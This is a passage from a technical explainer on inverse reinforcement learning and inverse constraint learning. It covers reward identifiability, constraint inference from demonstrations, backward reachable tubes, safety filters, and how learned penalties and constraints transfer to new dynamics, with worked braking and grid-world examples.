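| Choice with the box | Around | Through |

Both explanations fit every past delivery, but they lead to different behavior once there is a box to collect. A robot that has learned a ban leaves the box behind, while one that has learned a dislike goes in to fetch it. If the designer replaces the old reward entirely, the ban still keeps the robot out, but the person's dislike no longer does.

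An observer who knew the task reward could infer the ban if the storeroom route is worth 9, but could not tell whether there is a ban if the route is worth 4.

More deliveries help distinguish a dislike from a ban only if the dislike is mild. If it lowers the value of the storeroom route to −3, even a noisy demonstrator will probably never use the route in 100 deliveries, and the record will look the same as it would under a ban. Similarly, more demonstrations reveal little about the size of a large penalty.

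### Rewards that lead to the same behaviour

Even without any rule, behaviour doesn't determine the reward. *Potential shaping* assigns an arbitrary number $u(s)$ to each state and changes the reward to

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) + u(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, u(s').$$

Shaping doesn't change the agent's best policy, because the loss at the next step cancels any gain, after discounting. On the two-column grid, the correction that added 0.7 points for entering R3 and subtracted one point for leaving was shaping, with $u = -1$ at R3 and zero elsewhere.

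The cancellation depends on the dynamics, since $P$ appears in the formula. Suppose the move from R2 to R3 now fails half the time and leaves the robot where it was. The robot still receives 0.7 for each attempt, but the later deduction, also worth 0.7 after discounting, follows only half of the attempts. Each attempt therefore adds an average of 0.35 points unrelated to the task, so a reward that explained the source perfectly can mislead the robot in the target.

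Shaping is the only ambiguity left for an idealised demonstrator that maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness, equal to $\lambda$ times the entropy of its choices. Here $\lambda$ is the weight on randomness, not a Lagrange multiplier. Under this *entropy regularisation*, the demonstrator takes every action with some positive probability, and we can infer from the frequencies how much the actions differ in value. With $\lambda = 1$, an action taken three times as often as another is worth $\ln 3$ more, or about 1.1 points. One number per state remains undetermined, which makes 100 numbers for a grid of 100 cells.

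### What it takes to recover the reward

A second demonstrator can supply the missing information if it has the same reward but faces different dynamics. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an exact test for when this works. Each demonstrator $i$ has a policy $\pi_i$, dynamics $P_i$, a discount factor $\gamma_i$ and an unknown value function $v_i$, which gives the total it expects from each state. The reward must satisfy

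$$r(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi_i(a \mid s) + v_i(s) - \gamma_i \sum_{s'} P_i(s' \mid s,a)\, v_i(s')$$

for both demonstrators. Setting the two right-hand sides equal gives one equation per state-action pair. A grid with 100 cells and four moves has 400 equations and 200 unknown values.

Adding the same constant to every reward changes no choice, so the demonstrations can't determine that constant. The reward is recoverable up to that constant exactly when the equations leave nothing else undetermined, which means that their coefficient matrix has rank $2S - 1$, or 199 on this grid. Rolland and colleagues found that a grid of this size met this condition when the two demonstrators' moves had random components of 20% and 40%, and also when the dynamics were identical and only the discount factors differed.

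If the state includes something that changes independently of everything the agent does, such as the wind, no number of demonstrators makes the reward recoverable up to a constant. An agent can still be trained to behave optimally in a particular target environment if every reward compatible with the demonstrations leads to optimal behaviour there. In a windy grid with 400 states, four demonstrators under different wind patterns were enough to train an optimal agent for other patterns, even though the reward remained ambiguous.

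*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extends this work to finite sets of demonstrations. The learned reward is guaranteed to transfer to any new dynamics if it comes from two demonstrators whose dynamics differ enough, but only to local changes if it comes from one. A designer who knows the range of likely target dynamics can also evaluate a learned reward by its worst true performance across a set of dynamics, as in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

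Constraints make the reward harder to recover even if the observer knows them exactly. Under entropy regularisation, reward shaping is the only ambiguity. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) shows that this result can fail under other regularisers or when safety constraints apply. Some regularisers let the demonstrator give an action zero probability, in which case the observer learns only that the action's value is low enough to rule it out, not how low it is.

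The difficulty with constraints comes from the Lagrange multiplier. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that, under a duality condition, a constrained demonstrator with a strictly convex regulariser, which removes the ties that soft limits otherwise produce, behaves like an unconstrained one with the penalised reward $r - \xi c$, where $\xi$ is the multiplier. Suppose a van driver may spend at most 10% of the time in a bus lane and uses the whole allowance. A reward $r$ with a multiplier of 2 explains this behaviour, but so does a reward $r + 3c$ with a multiplier of 5, because both give $r - 2c$. The behaviour therefore doesn't show how much the driver likes the bus lane, and could do so only if the allowance changed.

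Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour warn against ignoring the constraint and recovering $r - \xi c$ by ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, because that reward reproduces the demonstrator's behaviour in the source task but may fail under new dynamics or new limits. They prove that transfer to arbitrary dynamics and constraints requires recovering the demonstrator's true reward up to a constant.

If the observer knows neither the reward nor the rule, even perfectly recovering the total of reward and penalty doesn't separate the two. A total of 4 for the storeroom route could be a task value of 4 with no penalty, or a task value of 9 with a penalty of 5 for breaking a rule. If the rule is a strict ban, the demonstrator never takes the forbidden action. The recovery results for entropy regularisation don't cover this case because they require every action to have positive probability.

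### Separating the task from the rule

Jang, Song and Park (2023), in *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition*, learn the total and then split it into a task reward and a remainder:

$$r = r_{\text{task}} + r_{\text{rest}}$$

The designer first chooses features that describe the task and allows only task rewards built from them. The method then searches these rewards for the one that explains the most behaviour, by minimising the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between $\pi_{\text{task}}$, the policy that follows from the task reward alone, and $\pi$, the policy that follows from the total reward. It treats what the task reward can't explain as the rule, and uses $-r_{\text{rest}}$ as the cost function.

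In one of their simulations, a robot carries an object on a tray and must not let it tilt by more than 15 degrees. The task features are the positions of the tray and the goal. A reward built from these two positions can explain why the tray moves towards the goal, but it can't depend on the object's angle. The method therefore has to use the remainder to explain why the demonstrator avoids tilting the object.

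The split is informative because the task features are restricted. If any task reward were allowed, the method could set $r_{\text{task}} = r$, which reduces the divergence to zero and leaves no rule. Jang and colleagues don't prove that their restriction always leaves exactly one split. For instance, a constant can move from one part to the other without changing either policy. This does no harm, because the limit they later place on the cost moves by the same constant.

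For the storeroom, the answer would depend largely on the choice of features. If the only task feature is the distance to the office, the task reward can't single out the storeroom, so the method learns a personal dislike of it as part of the rule. If a second task feature marks the storeroom, the method can mistake a real ban for part of the task reward. To tell a dislike from a ban, the method relies on the designer to know which features belong to the task and which to the rule, and it can fail if the same feature matters to both.

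In each round of training, an inverse reinforcement learner compares the demonstrations with the current policy and updates the total reward. The method then estimates the long-run value of each action twice, once under the total reward and once under the task reward, and adjusts the task reward to bring the two sets of action probabilities closer. To save computation, the method calculates both estimates as if the robot will follow the full, rule-abiding policy after the current step, so the "task policy" only approximates what an agent with no rule would do.

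For a new task, the designer supplies a new task reward and solves a constrained problem with the learned cost. The limit is the highest cost of any step in the demonstrations:

$$\xi = \max_{(s,a)\ \text{in the demonstrations}} -r_{\text{rest}}(s,a)$$

The limit and the cost therefore always have the same scale, which the merged method of Hugessen and colleagues doesn't ensure for soft constraints.

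However, the limit is loose. If most demonstrated steps have a cost near 0.1 and one clumsy step has a cost of 0.8, the limit is 0.8 everywhere. Jang and colleagues say they regulate the cost at each step, but their written objective restricts only the average. A policy could meet an average limit of 0.8 with costs of 0.4 on half its steps and 1.2 on the other half, even though no demonstrated step had a cost above 0.8. In their simulations, the method still broke the rules less often in new settings than five rival methods did.

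### Mixing behaviour that is known to be safe

An agent can also learn a constraint without working out what the demonstrators wanted. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) assumes only that every demonstrator obeyed the same limits. Its method, Convex Constraint Learning for Reinforcement Learning (CoCoRL), uses the fact that a mixture of safe policies is also safe.

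If an agent tosses a coin at the start of each run to choose between two policies, its expected visits to each state-action pair are the average of theirs. So is its expected cost, because cost is linear in visits. Suppose the limit is 0.5 and two demonstrators have expected costs of 0.2 and 0.4. An agent that follows the cheaper policy with probability $w$ has an expected cost of

$$0.2w + 0.4(1-w).$$

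This is 0.3 for an even mixture and never more than 0.4, so every mixture is safe. The argument holds even if the demonstrators aren't good at their tasks and the learner doesn't know the limit.

In practice, the learner describes each policy by its expected totals for a list of features, such as time spent speeding. It assumes that every unknown cost is a weighted sum of these features. It permits a policy if the policy's totals fall in the convex hull of the demonstrators' totals, which is the set of all weighted averages of those totals. Each flat face of the hull becomes a cost function with a limit. A standard constrained learner can then use these limits with any new reward.

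The hull can exclude safe policies. With time spent speeding as the only feature, and the costs above as the demonstrators' totals, the hull is the interval from 0.2 to 0.4. It excludes a safe policy at 0.45, because the demonstrations fit a limit of 0.4 as well as the true limit of 0.5. It also excludes a policy at 0.1, which speeds less than either demonstrator, because the method doesn't assume that less speeding is safer. Lindner and colleagues prove that no larger set is guaranteed to be safe without further assumptions. For any policy outside the hull, there are rewards and limits under which the demonstrators behaved optimally and that policy breaks a rule.

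The possibilities narrow if we assume that the demonstrators were optimal and that their rewards are also weighted sums of the features. In the example with one feature, suppose the demonstrator at 0.4 would have earned less at 0.2. It must then prefer higher values and would have gone beyond 0.4 if it could, so any achievable policy above 0.4 must be forbidden. This recovers part of the information lost when the reward is unknown, but it depends on the demonstrator being optimal. If the limit is 0.5 and a policy at 0.45 was available, the demonstrator was not optimal and the conclusion is wrong.

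Under a hard rule, the method can be extremely cautious. If the features are the visits to every state-action pair, the hull contains no policy that takes an action nobody demonstrated. If the reward is also linear in those features, the best policy in the hull is one of the demonstrations. Lindner and colleagues obtain new behaviour by using fewer features. In a driving simulator, they tracked only speeding, driving too close, collisions and leaving the road. These features did not include the direction of travel, so a constraint learned from left and right turns could also apply to a car going straight. As with the storeroom, the designer's choice of features determines what may vary from task to task.

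To be optimal on new tasks, the method needs demonstrations that cover the corners of the truly safe set, which are the extreme combinations of feature totals that the rules allow. If past and future rewards come from the same distribution and the demonstrators are optimal, the demonstrations eventually cover every corner that matters. For a safe set with eight corners, the bound requires about 810 demonstrations to keep the chance of losing any reward on a new task below 5%. The method also needs accurate feature totals for each demonstrator. A driver who speeds 25% of the time on average may speed for only 10% of one trip, so a single recording can make an unsafe policy look safe.

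The theorem about reusing the limits with a new reward assumes that the dynamics stay the same. The safety argument would still hold if they changed, because a policy whose new totals fall inside the old hull still obeys every limit. But there may be no such policy under the new dynamics. Suppose the true rule allows driving too close up to 20% of the time, and the demonstrators do it between 5% and 10% of the time. In a city where the most careful driver possible does it 15% of the time, the learned constraint rules out every policy, although the true rule still allows some.

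Lindner and colleagues also explain why they don't learn one penalty for all tasks. Suppose a guard chooses between two doors at each step and may spend at most half the time at either, so the only permitted policy is an equal split. In one task, both doors earn one point; in another, the left door earns nothing and the right door earns one point. An equal split is optimal under a penalty only if the two doors are worth the same after the penalty is subtracted. The first task requires equal penalties, while the second requires the right door's penalty to be one point larger. No single penalty meets both requirements, even though the observer knows both rewards. A constraint can produce the equal split in both tasks because its multipliers may differ between them. The counterexample depends on a soft limit that forces the guard to randomise. For a hard rule and a bounded range of rewards,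 Massiani and colleagues' result implies that one sufficiently large penalty can still work.

### Demonstrators with different preferences

Watching several people can help separate a ban from a dislike. Suppose half of all people would avoid the storeroom by choice and the other half would use it if allowed. Seeing one person avoid it doubles the odds in favour of a ban, and seeing ten people all avoid it multiplies the odds by 1,024. This assumes their tastes are independent. If the storeroom smells terrible, all ten may avoid it without any ban.

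Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, build a learner for demonstrators who share hard constraints but have different preferences. It receives unlabelled trajectories and the number of preference types. Each type has its own weights on a common list of features. The algorithm repeats three steps:

1. It estimates how likely each trajectory is to come from each type.
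2. It updates each type's weights and its share of the population.
3. It forbids unvisited states one at a time, as long as each addition improves the likelihood of all the trajectories by more than a threshold.

The third step resembles Scobee and Sastry's search, except that the learner must estimate the rewards while it looks for the rules.

The main example is a six-by-six grid with grass, rocks, water and ordinary ground. Ten trajectories come from a demonstrator that prefers grass and ten from one that prefers rocks. Both start in the same corner and walk to the opposite one, and neither may enter water. The learner recovered the two preferences and marked the water as forbidden, but it also forbade several harmless cells that neither demonstrator had visited. With the number of trajectories fixed at 20, the rate of false prohibitions rose slightly as the grid grew.

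To test whether separating the preferences matters, Shah and colleagues ran the same procedure with one type and with two on 50 random sets of mixed demonstrations. The table gives means and standard deviations:

| Measure | One type | Two types |
|---|---|---|
| Inferred prohibitions that were correct | 86% ± 18 | 87% ± 16 |
| True prohibitions found | 94% ± 14 | 96% ± 11 |
| Permitted cells wrongly forbidden | 2.2% ± 2.7 | 2.1% ± 2.6 |

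Modelling two types fitted the trajectories significantly better, but the learner still forbade nearly the same cells. In a separate comparison on a five-by-five grid, the full method's constraints had a mean squared error of 0.027, compared with 0.25 for an earlier maximum-likelihood method and 0.36 for Anwar and colleagues' method. The version with one type also had an error of about 0.027 in its own test, so separating the preferences probably doesn't explain the advantage over the older methods.

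The learner also gave water a negative weight in both types' rewards, so it represented water as both a constraint and a penalty. Once the learner has forbidden every water cell, the weight no longer affects the predicted trajectories, so further demonstrations on the same map can't correct it. The duplication would matter on a new map, which Shah and colleagues did not test. The learned constraint is a list of cells on the old map, so of the two, only the penalty could carry over directly.

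## What happens when the dynamics change

A driver approaching a wall must slow down earlier if the car has weaker brakes, even though the wall is in the same place. A learner observes only the slowing down. To produce a rule for cars with different brakes, it has to work out how much of that behaviour comes from the wall and how much from the brakes.

### The point of no return

A car moving at speed $v$ and braking at a constant rate $b$ stops in a distance of $v^2/(2b)$. At 20 m/s, this is 25 m if the car brakes at 8 m/s² and 50 m if it brakes at 4 m/s². A car travelling at this speed 20 m from a wall hasn't hit it yet, but will do so even with the stronger brakes.

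The failure set contains only the states in which the car has already hit the wall. The *backward reachable tube* also includes every state from which the car can no longer avoid hitting it. If $d$ is the distance to the wall, these are the states with

$$d < \frac{v^2}{2b}.$$

The brakes affect the tube but not the failure set. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) makes the same distinction for robots in general. A robot that satisfies a constraint now can still be unable to avoid breaking it later because of its dynamics, the limits of its motors, disturbances or changes in its surroundings.

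Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, argue that inverse constraint learning recovers the backward reachable tube, the set of states from which failure is unavoidable, and not the failure set itself. By their Lemma 4.1, a demonstrator that must stay out of the failure set has the same best policies as one that has the same task but must stay out of the tube. This is because a demonstrator that never fails can never have entered the tube, and one that avoids the tube also avoids the failure set inside it. We therefore can't tell from safe driving whether the rule forbids only crashes or also being too close and too fast to avoid one.

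This argument requires runs long enough for an unavoidable failure to happen. If the task and the recording both end at a finish line 10 m before the wall, a driver can cross the line at full speed without a recorded crash. The demonstrator must also allow for the worst disturbances, because the paper defines the tube by assuming that disturbances such as wind always push the robot towards failure. A driver who relies on good conditions may pass through the tube without failing.

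### Why a classifier returns the tube

The lemma rules out neither explanation. Theorem 4.2 shows which one a learner returns if it works by distinguishing the demonstrator's states from its own, as Kim and colleagues' method does.

In the first round, the learner has no constraint, and a bonus for randomness makes it visit every state at least occasionally. A classifier then compares how often the learner and the demonstrator visit each state. If these frequencies are $\rho_L(s)$ and $\rho_E(s)$, the best possible classifier gives the cost

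$$\hat c(s) = \ln \frac{\rho_L(s)}{\rho_E(s)}.$$

The demonstrator never visits the tube, so $\rho_E$ is zero and the cost is infinite there. It also has a bonus for randomness, so it visits every state outside the tube, where the cost is finite. The cost is therefore infinite only in the tube.

The theorem covers only one round of learning and assumes exact optimisation, a classifier that can represent any function, and a demonstrator random enough to visit every safe state. The learner also has to distinguish an infinite cost from a large finite one. A safe state that accounts for 3% of the learner's time and 1% of the demonstrator's has a cost of $\ln 3$, or about 1.1. With a limited number of recordings, the learner can't distinguish a safe state that the demonstrator missed from part of the tube. Qadri and colleagues point out that demonstrations of several tasks reduce the need for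 randomness, because together they cover more of the safe states. The tasks must share the same dynamics and rule.

Qadri and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated car-like robot whose state is its position and heading. It had to steer around a circular obstacle of radius 1 while a disturbance of up to 0.6 pushed it in each direction. An agile version could adjust its forward speed and turning rate by up to 1.5, and a less agile version by up to 0.7. For each version, Qadri and colleagues used Kim and colleagues' method to learn a constraint from about 200 demonstrations with different starts and goals. They also computed the true tubes numerically from the known obstacle, on a grid of eight million states.

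The agile robot's tube was close to the obstacle itself, and the less agile robot's tube was larger. In the published maps, each learned constraint resembles the tube of the robot it came from. Qadri and colleagues attribute the errors in the maps to parts of the state space that the demonstrations hardly covered. They suspect that earlier studies missed the distinction between tube and obstacle because those studies mostly used agile robots.

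The evidence that the constraint matches the tube is mostly visual. The paper also reports classification scores averaged over three training runs, but the chart's caption describes them as a comparison with the true failure set. If the caption is right, the scores don't test the match with the tube.

### Carrying the boundary to another car

Suppose one learner watches the car with strong brakes and another watches the car with weak brakes. Each recovers its own car's tube, so at 20 m/s the first learns a boundary 25 m from the wall and the second learns one at 50 m. A designer then installs each boundary in both cars as a safety filter, which lets the car drive freely until it reaches the boundary and then brakes as hard as possible:

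| What the designer carries over | Result with strong brakes | Result with weak brakes |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary learned from strong brakes | Stops just before the wall | Hits the wall at 14 m/s |
| Boundary learned from weak brakes | Stops 25 m early | Stops just before the wall |
| Position of the wall | Can compute its own boundary, 25 m | Can compute its own boundary, 50 m |

The boundary learned with strong brakes is dangerous in the car with weak brakes, while the one learned with weak brakes is safe in both cars but needlessly strict for the car with strong brakes. Thirty metres from the wall, the car with strong brakes could safely travel at 21.9 m/s, but this stricter boundary limits it to 15.5 m/s, which makes any task that requires passing that point at 20 m/s impossible. The position of the wall is valid for both cars, provided that each uses its own stopping distance.

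Yue and colleagues' Lemma 5.2 doesn't rule out the crash in the table, because it covers only actions that were already tempting in the source. The demonstrator, which had strong brakes, drove at 20 m/s when 40 m from the wall, so the learner had no reason to assign that action a cost.

The crash happens because the filter acts only at the boundary. If the car with weak brakes instead plans its whole route using its own dynamics, the boundary learned with strong brakes keeps it safe. This works because the learned set includes the crash, and the only way to stay out of it is to start braking 50 m from the wall.

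Qadri and colleagues analyse this kind of planning for robots of different agility. They conclude that a constraint from a less agile robot makes a more agile one too cautious, as in the braking example. They also conclude that a constraint from a moderately agile robot makes a less agile one too cautious, but this doesn't follow from their assumptions. They assume that the less agile robot's tube contains the other robot's tube. From any state outside its own tube, the less agile robot can avoid failure forever without entering that tube, and so without entering the smaller one inside it. The transferred constraint therefore rules out nothing that the less agile robot could safely do. In the braking example, it gives the right boundary of 50 m.

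Qadri and colleagues argue this part of the paper without testing a learned constraint on a robot with different dynamics. They suggest two ways to make constraints more portable. One is to collect demonstrations under several dynamics, learn a constraint from each, and forbid only the states that every constraint forbids. For the two cars, those states are the tube of the car with strong brakes. The forbidden set would shrink to the wall alone only if some demonstrator could stop almost instantly.

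The designer could instead learn the constraint from features that don't depend on the dynamics. A learner given the car's position but not its speed can't mark "too fast at 40 m" as forbidden. If the demonstrators sometimes roll slowly up to the wall, every position in front of it is clearly permitted, so only the wall can be forbidden. The learner recovers the failure set because the designer decided in advance that the rule is about position.

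### A soft constraint that was only just strict enough

With a soft constraint, a change of dynamics can cause violations even if the cost is on the right state and the agent plans for its new environment. Yue and colleagues give an example on their two-column, five-row grid, where the shortest route runs through a cell with a true cost of 1. The agent reaches this cell after two steps, so the discount factor multiplies its cost by $0.7^2 = 0.49$. (The paper prints the exponent as −2, which would make later costs count for more than earlier ones.) The limit is 0.8 times the same factor, so we can divide the factor out and compare each expected cost with 0.8.

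In the source, every move succeeds and the demonstrator takes the detour. A learned cost of 0.85 explains this as well as the true cost of 1 does, because both exceed the limit. In the target, the move up into the cell succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise takes the agent to the right:

| Environment | Expected true cost of the short route | Expected learned cost | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
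| Source | 1 | 0.85 | 0.8 | Both costs forbid the route |
| Target | 0.9 | 0.765 | 0.8 | Only the true cost forbids it |

The agent takes the short route and exceeds the true limit, although neither the reward nor the rule has changed. A learned cost of 0.85 fails this way whenever the move succeeds with a probability between 0.8 and about 0.94. As with a learned penalty, the value is too close to the minimum set by the demonstrations to allow for the change. A limit of zero would avoid the problem.

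The example works only if policies can't randomise. If they could, the best permitted policy in the source would take the short route 80% of the time, which uses up the limit exactly. A learner that knew the limit could then infer that the cost was 1, because a cost of 0.85 would have let the demonstrator take the short route more often. For soft constraints, Yue and colleagues assume that the demonstrator doesn't randomise, so the ambiguity remains in their setting.

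### How much performance a transferred cost can lose

Yue and colleagues' Theorem 5.7 concerns performance in the target environment. It assumes that the true rule is the same in both environments and that the agent receives a small bonus for randomness. The loss is the truly optimal policy's shortfall under the learned cost, their usual measure of transfer. Apart from constant factors, the bound has the form

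$$\text{loss} \;\lesssim\; \frac{1}{\eta}\left(D \sin\theta + \sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon_1}{\sigma}}\,\right)^2.$$

Here $D$ is the distance between the true and learned costs, $\theta$ measures how much the dynamics have changed, and $\varepsilon_1$ is the loss with the new reward and multiplier but the old dynamics. The constants $\eta$ and $\sigma$ depend on the environment and the bonus for randomness.

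The angle $\theta$ comes from potential shaping, which can't be identified from demonstrations. For given dynamics, the possible shaping terms form a linear subspace (the equivalent of a plane in many dimensions), and $\theta$ is the largest principal angle between the source and target subspaces. If $\theta$ is zero, any two costs that differ only by shaping in the source also differ only by shaping in the target.

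For example, suppose there are two rooms, a robot can stay in its room or switch to the other, and $\gamma = 0.7$. Switching always works in the source. In the target, $\theta$ is 0.9 degrees if switching fails 10% of the time, 6.7 degrees if it fails half the time, and 35 degrees if it always fails. When $\varepsilon_1$ is zero, the bound is proportional to $\sin^2\theta$, so it is about 58 times as large at a failure rate of 50% as at 10%.

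The same error in the cost also does more harm in a target that needs a larger multiplier $\lambda'$. The proof compares rewards of the form $r' - \lambda' c$, so the error should be multiplied by $\lambda'$, but the published bound leaves this factor out.

The theorem also relies on the strong assumption that, under every policy, the agent spends at least a fraction $\mu_{\min}$ of its discounted time in each permitted state. A robot that always starts in the same place and can choose to stay there violates this assumption. The assumption can hold if each run starts in a permitted state chosen at random, or if slips eventually carry the robot everywhere.

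Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee is weak. If $\alpha$ is the weight on randomness, then

$$\eta = \alpha\, \mu_{\min} (1-\gamma)^2.$$

On a grid with nine permitted cells, $\mu_{\min}$ can't exceed one ninth, so with $\gamma = 0.7$ the factor $1/\eta$ is at least $100/\alpha$. The constant $\sigma$ shrinks exponentially as rewards grow relative to $\alpha$. With penalised rewards of up to 1 and $\alpha = 0.1$, the exponential factor in $\sigma$ is about $10^{-29}$, so almost any positive $\varepsilon_1$ makes the bound useless. The theorem shows which changes matter, but a designer could hardly use it to certify a particular transfer. A small loss doesn't guarantee safety either, because the bonus for randomness gives every action, including forbidden ones, some probability.

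### Planning for dynamics that are not known exactly

An agent can violate even a correct constraint if its policy relies on the wrong dynamics. Sun, He and colleagues point out in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Under Model Mismatch* (2024) that a policy that satisfies a constraint during training may easily violate it in a real environment with different dynamics. They therefore look for policies that satisfy the constraint despite such differences.

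*Robust Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Model Misspecification* (Xu and Liu, 2024) extends this idea to constraints that the learner must infer. Xu and Liu show that a mismatch between the training and deployment environments can make inferred constraints much less reliable and lead to unsafe movements. Their method adds an opponent whose actions represent errors in the dynamics. The agent learns a policy that remains safe against this opponent, and the method adjusts the constraint until the agent's behaviour matches the demonstrations.

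In the braking example, an opponent that could reduce the braking rate to 4 m/s² would force the agent to start braking 50 m from the wall. This is safe for both cars, but the first car has better brakes and would start braking earlier than it needs to. A car with weaker brakes than the opponent could simulate would still hit the wall, since braking at 3 m/s² takes 67 m. Yue and colleagues note that Xu and Liu's approach covers a predefined set of dynamics with limited variation.

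Uncertain dynamics also undermine the usual way of enforcing a constraint, which is to adjust a Lagrange multiplier. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) shows that strong duality generally fails when the agent must allow for the worst case among several possible dynamics. Paternain and colleagues' proof of strong duality relied on a policy's visit frequencies, which vary with the dynamics. Without strong duality, methods that adjust a multiplier may fail to find the best permitted policy. The 2025 paper proposes an algorithm that works on the constrained problem directly, without a multiplier.

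### Using the tube as a safety filter

If a robot's dynamics stay the same, learning the tube can help, because the failure set alone gives no warning before a crash. Qadri and colleagues add that knowing the tube can speed up policy search. They compare the tube to a value function, which makes the best policy easier to find but is harder to transfer than a reward function.

Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, use the learned set to build a safety filter. A control barrier function $B$ is at least zero in the states that the robot can keep safe. The filter receives an action from an ordinary controller and changes it as little as possible to satisfy

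$$\frac{dB}{dt} + \alpha B \ge 0,$$

where $\alpha$ is now a positive constant of the filter. The robot may approach the boundary $B = 0$, but it must slow its approach and never cross.

The method needs the dynamics, demonstrations and a reference controller that does the task without regard for safety. It trains a constraint function to distinguish states the filtered controller visits from states in the demonstrations. This function labels simulated states as safe or unsafe, and the method trains $B$ on these labels.

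The table compares the resulting filter with one trained on true labels and with ROCBF, an earlier method that treats states at the edge of the demonstrated region as unsafe. Each entry gives the percentage of runs that ended in a collision, followed by the percentage that succeeded:

| Simulated system | Learned labels | True labels | ROCBF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot | 0 / 81 | 0 / 86 | 0 / 10 |
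| Inverted pendulum | 0.2 / 99.8 | 0.6 / 99.4 | 5 / 95 |
| Car | 1.8 / 97.6 | 0.3 / 99.6 | 69 / 6 |
| Quadrotor | 17 / 77 | 1.5 / 98 | 75 / 0 |

The learned labels were almost as good as the true ones for the pendulum and the car, but much worse for the quadrotor. Part of that gap came from a shortcut that postpones training the barrier function until the last round. Without the shortcut, the quadrotor's collision rate fell to 9% and its success rate rose to 88%, while training took about 25% longer. The point robot can stop instantly, so its tube is the same as the obstacle. Its learned constraint covered the obstacle correctly but also marked distant regions the demonstrations never reached.

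Yang and Sibai did not test a filter on a robot with different dynamics. The braking example shows what could go wrong. A barrier function for the car with strong brakes is $B = d - v^2/16$. When a car brakes at rate $b$, this changes at the rate

$$\frac{dB}{dt} = -v + \frac{vb}{8}.$$

At the boundary, full braking at 8 m/s² keeps $B$ constant, as the filter requires. With the weaker brakes, $B$ falls at a rate of at least $v/2$ whatever the car does, so no available action satisfies the filter. Correcting the value of $b$ in the formula doesn't solve this, because $B$ is still based on the old brakes. The designer can repair the filter by treating the old tube as a failure set and computing a new tube from it under the new dynamics, which gives the correct boundary of 50 m.

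### Failures that penalties share

A rule stored as a penalty has the same problems with the tube as one stored as a constraint. Lemma 4.1 describes the demonstrator's behavior, so it applies however the learner stores the rule. A penalty for driving at 20 m/s within 25 m of the wall starts too close to the wall for the weaker brakes, just as a constraint does. In Yue and colleagues' analysis of changes between environments, the dynamics enter in the same form for penalties and costs.

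A penalty on the crash itself is still in the right place when the brakes get weaker, but it can become too small. The sufficient penalty in Massiani and colleagues' formula grows with the longest possible delay between the point of no return and the failure. At 20 m/s, a car that brakes fully from just inside the tube takes about 2.5 seconds to reach the wall with strong brakes and 5 seconds with weak ones. With ten time steps per second and $\gamma = 0.99$, discounting alone raises the sufficient penalty by 29%, and the extra time to collect reward before the crash raises it further. A hard limit on crashes doesn't depend on the delay.

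Both encodings also suffer if the learner is wrong about the dynamics in the source environment. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that none of the standard models of a demonstrator is robust to errors in the dynamics or the discount factor. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) concludes that very mild errors in the assumed model can cause very large errors in the inferred reward. These results apply most directly to penalties learned through inverse reinforcement learning, but a constraint learner also has to predict where the actions the demonstrator avoided would have led.

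For example, suppose the demonstrator's car has weak brakes, but the learner models them as strong. The learner sees the car start braking 50 m from the wall, when 25 m would be enough under its model. It may infer a rule against driving at 20 m/s between those two points, and it would make this mistake whether it stored the rule as a constraint or as a penalty. Learning the dynamics from the same demonstrations only partly helps. Zhang and colleagues do this, and one limitation they list is that their method depends on the learned dynamics away from the demonstrated paths. Safe demonstrations don't show a car braking too late, so the learner has to extrapolate to predict what would happen.

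## What the transfer experiments found

A learned penalty can fail in a new task, but we can't tell from the theory how often this happens with the penalties that algorithms learn in practice. The most direct evidence comes from Yue and colleagues, who transferred learned penalties and learned constraints to the same new simulated environments. Several earlier studies also tested transfer but used the learned rules differently.

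### Four grids with a more valuable goal

Yue and colleagues built four seven-by-seven grids, each with a different arrangement of forbidden cells. The agent starts in the bottom-left corner and can move in eight directions. It earns a reward only at the goal, which is in the top-right corner of three grids and the top-left corner of the fourth. Each entry into a forbidden cell has a cost of 1.

The goal is worth 1 point in every source environment. In the targets, it is worth 2 points in the first grid, 7 in the second and third, and 15 in the fourth. The share of random moves also rises from 5% to 10%. Each learner estimated its penalty or cost function in the source, and Yue and colleagues then used that estimate to train policies in the target. They averaged the results over three random seeds.

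The policies trained with the penalty entered forbidden cells in the target environments. Those trained with the constraint met both standards of success. They obeyed the rule, with the cost settling at about zero, and their task reward approached what a demonstrator would earn there.

This was a severe test for the penalty, because raising the goal's reward widens the reward gap in proportion. Leaving aside the extra random moves, a penalty could still work under the four new rewards only if it was more than 2, 7, 7 and 15 times the smallest one that explained the demonstrations. Nothing in the demonstrations would lead a learner to leave such a margin. Yue and colleagues give no reason for choosing these four rewards, so the failures are weak evidence of how often a penalty would fail on an ordinary new task.

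The test was fairly easy for the constraint. The goal and the forbidden cells stayed where they were, so the best permitted route changed little, if at all. The learners could also ask what the demonstrator would do in any cell. An agent that copied those answers would probably have done almost as well as the one with the constraint, but the experiment didn't include such an agent. It also can't reveal failures that occur when a new goal leads the agent towards forbidden cells that the demonstrator had no reason to enter.

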